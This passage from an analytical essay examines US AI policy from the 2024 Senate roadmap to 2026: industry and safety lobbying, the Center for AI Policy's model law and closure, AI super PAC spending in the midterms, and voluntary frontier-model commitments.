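Most civil society groups disliked the roadmap. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected their reactions in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called the forums "a stalling tactic". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the senators barely acknowledged discrimination by software that screens tenants and job applicants. Spencer Overton, a law professor, found the word "bias" only three times in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote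 the AI Bill of Rights, thought it telling that the groups celebrating the roadmap had always opposed any AI regulation.

Schumer replied that he had never meant the roadmap to be a bill. He told the Senate that committees do the legislating and that he hoped they would pass something by the end of the year. That is how Congress works, but a year of meetings had still ended without any legislative text.

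### Was lobbying the cause?

IBM's Padilla told Politico that IBM's lobbyists had outmanoeuvred the safety lobby, which had "fewer ties in the nation's capital" and knew less about how Washington works, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Padilla was in a position to know what IBM's lobbyists had done, but he also had an obvious interest in claiming that they had done it well. The newsletter mentions no bill they stopped or lawmaker they persuaded.

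His explanation is only partly convincing. The safety groups had registered their first lobbyists only a few months earlier, so they had less experience. But their main funder had paid for Horizon fellows in the offices of all three senators who wrote the roadmap with Schumer. If ties to Senate offices alone had decided the result, the roadmap should have been more favorable to licensing.

ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story from September 2024, reported that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI had made progress. Tanglis and O'Grady reason similarly when they write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". But most bills in Congress make no progress whether or not anyone lobbies against them, so the lack of progress is weak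 evidence that the lobbying worked.

The story is more useful on how the lobbying worked. Lobbyists spent much of their time explaining the technology with slides and briefing papers. Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, a trade group, called this "the primary thing that we do". Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, said the briefings build trust because the lobbyist isn't asking for a vote. Both sides could do this, but companies had more people to send and knew more about the newest models. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared an academic's position to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

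Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who works on AI, told the Associated Press that the lobbyists' constant theme was "don't do what the EU has done" and that he had not heard anyone defend the European approach. WTOP reported that Beyer rejected that approach too. These accounts don't show whether lobbyists changed lawmakers' minds or told them what they already believed.

Wei and colleagues made the most careful attempt to find out how industry influences AI policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interview sessions with policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and think tank employees. Four of the sessions were with experts at European or British organisations. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered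 most in AI.

Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 sessions. Agenda-setting is influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by telling them that regulation would make the US lose an arms race with China. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 sessions. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would donate to like-minded candidates, and one interviewee thought many elected officials had taken this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Another recalled that Schumer's former top aide had gone to work for Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the first Insight Forum.

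The researchers count a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, although many worried about how much influence industry had. Most thought capture would produce weak rules or none. The fear that IBM and Meta had expressed, that companies would use regulation against competitors, came up in only three sessions.

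The study supports the idea that industry helped set the agenda, but it cannot show how much difference this made. The sample was small and not random, and only two interviewees came from Congress. The interviews took place months before the roadmap. RAND, which had its own part in the debate, funded the work and employed the lead researcher as a fellow. The researchers excluded influence from groups outside industry, so they could not compare the companies with the advocates, who had been setting the agenda in 2023.

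### Other explanations

Lawmakers' existing scepticism explains much of the outcome, especially in the House, which Republicans controlled. Besides Obernolte, Frank Lucas, who chaired the House science committee, urged caution about strict rules in October 2023, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*. Speaker Mike Johnson said after the task force's first meeting that he wanted no regulation that "stifles innovation", though he accepted a need for some guardrails. A licensing bill would have had to get past all three. Industry also lobbied in 2023 and may have influenced their views, but the 2024 campaign cannot have created them.

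Lobbyists also had very little to defeat. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework contained no statutory language, and even sympathetic readers found the roadmap short of detail. A lawmaker who wanted to support licensing could not tell which models it would cover or what an applicant would have to prove. Lobbying may partly explain why nobody settled these questions, since a company that controls the agenda doesn't have to fight a bill. But the advocates could have published a full draft without anyone's permission, and Alstott had chosen not to publish his.

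The best evidence that Congress itself was the obstacle is the failure of a bill that industry wanted. The CREATE AI Act would have set up a national computing resource for AI researchers. The roadmap's four senators endorsed it, the Chamber of Commerce had long supported its aim, and Obernolte was still hoping in November 2024 that it would pass. If a research bill with support in both parties could not get through, it is not surprising that a controversial licensing law failed too.

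A modest amount of lobbying can still be enough to stop a bill. Obernolte has said that any substantive AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, which means 41 senators can block one. Opponents of regulation therefore only had to keep a minority doubtful, while supporters had to win over both parties and agree on a text.

People who wanted regulation also disagreed about what it was for. The civil rights groups that attacked the roadmap mostly wanted protection from biased algorithms, deepfakes and surveillance, and few mentioned catastrophe. Even specialists in catastrophic risk differed over the details. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Frazier that rules on biological risks should depend on what a model can do, not on how much computing power it uses, which Altman had called the easiest cutoff. The two camps shared some common ground, because Kak and West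 also wanted companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them. But the camps had no shared bill to put before Congress.

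## How did safety advocates respond, and did industry keep its advantage?

AI safety advocates answered the industry campaign with a model law and national security briefings, and two researchers proposed an alliance with critics of AI's present harms. None of this produced a strong federal law, and the group that wrote the model law ran out of money in 2025. Industry kept its lead in lobbying but not in elections. In 2026 the main pro-industry election network lost every competitive general-election race it entered, and groups that wanted more regulation outspent it. By then the safety side had its own rich corporate backer, Anthropic.

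### The responses of 2024

When effective altruists discussed Politico's report online in May 2024, one commenter objected that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as strange and possibly sinister. The objection is only partly fair, because Bordelon had also exposed technology companies' funding of congressional staff. Another commenter shared Lieu's complaint that the advocates had failed to explain the danger clearly, and said they needed a case that was neither alarmist nor vague.

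In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy published a full bill, the Responsible Advanced AI Act, while the Blumenthal–Hawley framework was still a one-page outline. The day after the Senate roadmap appeared, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination."

Under the model law, which Green-Lowe described in a May 2025 appeal for donations, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models would have to undergo private audits. A small government office would check the audits and could block a release if it found them unsatisfactory, which makes the proposal a form of licensing. Victims of an AI disaster that cost them at least $1 billion could sue together. The government would also get emergency powers to act against a system that was escaping human control. In April 2025 the group rewrote the bill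 to rely more on auditors and less on bureaucracy, hoping to attract Republicans.

Advocates could now show lawmakers what a licensing law would look like, but the draft came late. Green-Lowe himself thinks they wasted their best opportunity in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed but they had no concrete policy to offer.

Green-Lowe also had an answer to the China argument. The bill would make large data centres improve their security and check who their customers were. He expected this to slow the flow of American technology to China more than the audits would slow American developers. This is plausible if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American work, as he believes. But he assumed full testing would add about three weeks, and an office with the power to refuse a release could take much longer.

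The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, was more cautious. It briefed lawmakers without asking for a vote. By 2026 it described its purpose as promoting policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against national security threats. The first of its four priorities was American leadership in chip manufacturing. The description did not mention human extinction, the subject of its parent organisation's famous statement.

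This language appeals to lawmakers who already worry about China, and it suits policies such as chip security, where advocates and China hawks later worked together against Nvidia. It is a poor basis for any rule that slows American developers, because advocates who use it concede that policy should protect the American lead. One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal complained that advocates avoid saying what they mean in order to "get in the right rooms", and that nobody will listen when they finally say it. Green-Lowe found that congressional staff met talk of a ban or pause with "blank stares", but invited him back to discuss mandatory audits. That suggests advocates could be franker than the Action Fund without losing their audience, as long as they asked for something Congress could imagine passing.

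Arnold and Toner (2024), who both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* that the advocates needed allies more than a new vocabulary. They wrote that "doomers", who fear catastrophe, and "ethicists", who care about harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions, were helping industry lobbyists by fighting each other.

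They proposed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons:

- more AI expertise in government, and more research on how to measure what AI systems can do;
- independent audits, with a public body to oversee the auditors, as there already is in accounting;
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with powers to investigate them;
- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management for high-stakes systems;
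- clear liability for developers whose products cause harm.

The list is sensible because better tests and an incident database are useful against both biased hiring tools and engineered pathogens. It also leaves out licensing. Arnold and Toner conceded that their proposals were not a comprehensive agenda, and someone who thinks the government must be able to stop a dangerous release would find them too weak.

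A broad coalition formed in 2025 to oppose a plan by Republicans in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in June that the opponents ranged from the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene to the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, and that 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, had asked Congress to drop the plan. The Senate removed it the next month by 99 votes to 1. Many of these opponents cared mainly about states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence of support for federal safety rules. But in this case the difficulty of passing anything through Congress helped those who wanted regulation.

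### What became of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy closed before that vote. With about six full-time staff on average, it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress. Green-Lowe was startled by how many congressional staffers had never heard that AI could pose a catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy's money had reached the senators who led on AI, but evidently not most of their colleagues.

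The meetings led three offices to accept the group's edits to their draft bills, such as one giving a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe does not name the offices, since that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot judge how much the edits mattered. The group was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to vet their customers.

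No strong AI safety law passed. Green-Lowe correctly points out that Congress passed very little in 2023 and 2024, and it would be unreasonable to expect six people to overcome that. The number of meetings shows that the group worked hard, but it doesn't measure how much influence the group had.

In 2024 several donors gave the group six-figure sums after a half-hour call. In 2025 Open Philanthropy and seven other funders gave it nothing. The group needed about $133,000 a month and had $150,000 left when Green-Lowe made his appeal. Transformer reported in early June that the group had shut down.

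Green-Lowe said the funders offered no specific criticism of the group's work. A former employee gave a fuller explanation that September in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. The group had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lost two founding members after disagreements about its direction. The former employee first blamed funders' hostility to advocacy, but gave the group's own mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funders. That makes the account more credible, since blaming the funders alone would have been easier.

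Funders still put little money into advocacy, which gets less than 3% of AI safety funding by the former employee's estimate. They worry that a clumsy advocate could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, while a failed research project usually just wastes money. This concern is reasonable, but it left the advocates with few lobbyists when their opponents had hundreds. The former employee's answer to whether the group had made a difference was "we don't really know".

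Two readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested other explanations. One thought Politico's coverage might have scared off prominent donors by tying them to the groups they funded. Another suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. Neither claimed to know that this had happened, and the second noted that Jaan Tallinn had funded the Center for AI Policy despite being an early investor in Anthropic.

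### Super PACs

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's White House adviser on AI, took up the attack on the advocates' donors. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a few donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. He also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

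The poll does not show that donors caused the difference, since the two countries differ in many other ways. The $1 billion also includes research, so it does not measure spending on propaganda. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the better objection when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about the extinction risk that the billionaires discuss. If the donors had shaped public opinion, extinction would presumably be among people's main worries.

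By then, both sides were building super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

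A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups spending on AI politics, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections. Even with this condition, a gift that pays for other work can free up money for campaigns.

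Anthropic's money changed the conflict-of-interest charge from 2023, when critics could point only to ties between the company and the advocates' main funder. Now a frontier developer was openly funding the campaign for regulation, while the president of its main competitor funded the opposing campaign. Anthropic was asking for rules that would apply to its own work, which counts in its favour, but the old worry about regulatory capture applies to it too.

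AI donors gave much more money than AI super PACs spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. That total, published in late September, includes money from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's sides. AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races by the count Stan uses, or $72.3 million by Gage's.

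Gage attributes $27.9 million of the spending to the pro-industry side and $44.4 million to its opponents. Not all of the opponents' money came from AI safety groups, since the total includes groups that object mainly to corporate control of AI. Still, the opponents outspent the pro-industry side by roughly three to two, even though industry had far outspent them on lobbying.

### The 2026 elections

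The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, more than two fifths of everything they spent on primaries.

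Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had beaten a prominent supporter of regulation even though the other side spent nearly twice as much. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not reject Bores's position. If Leading the Future aimed to frighten other candidates away from the subject, the result gave them little reason to avoid it.

Leading the Future then became more careful. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. It backed candidates in three competitive races, and all three lost. The largest was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat.

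Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres had helped them. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to industry's campaign against regulation. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Her figures combine the two industries, so they do not measure AI money alone.

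Party explains much of this, since most of the Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans lost. All eleven candidates targeted by two other groups critical of the AI industry were defeated, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage herself warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the national swing to Democrats.

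The local votes on data centres are better evidence of what the public thought about the industry, because voters had no party labels to follow. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states. However, they were judging buildings in their own communities, and someone can oppose a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills without having any view on catastrophic risk. The industry's loss of public support therefore did not necessarily mean more support for AI safety advocates.

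Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million and says it will be back in 2028. But in October, OpenAI's Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### New rules, mostly voluntary

Federal policy had begun to move before the election. In June 2026 Trump, who had revoked Biden's order on AI, signed his own order on the review of frontier models. It gives the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before developers release them to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Industry got much of the reduction it wanted, though the drafts don't show who persuaded the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

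Obernolte's change was more surprising, because he had long opposed licensing. In June 2026 he and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. A safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

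In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements include independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, and vary with the size of the developer. Much of this was on Arnold and Toner's list. Obernolte had earlier preferred to regulate each use of AI separately. He now accepted that general-purpose models need rules of their own, though he had not accepted licensing.

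The bill's uniform national standards could undo some of what advocates have already won. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require transparency and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Replacing these laws with a weak federal one would benefit Leading the Future, but a strong federal law would cover the whole country.

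In September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick way forward. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. If it does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The White House chose voluntary commitments, and on 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was also considering whether to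 give the accord legal force.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

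Meta and Nvidia, which Politico had named among the opponents of strict rules in 2024, have promised to let outsiders audit their safety work. But Green-Lowe warned in 2025 that auditors have little bargaining power when a company has no legal duty to hire them, and that companies often give them limited access or too little time. His model law would have let the government block a release after an inadequate audit. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits.
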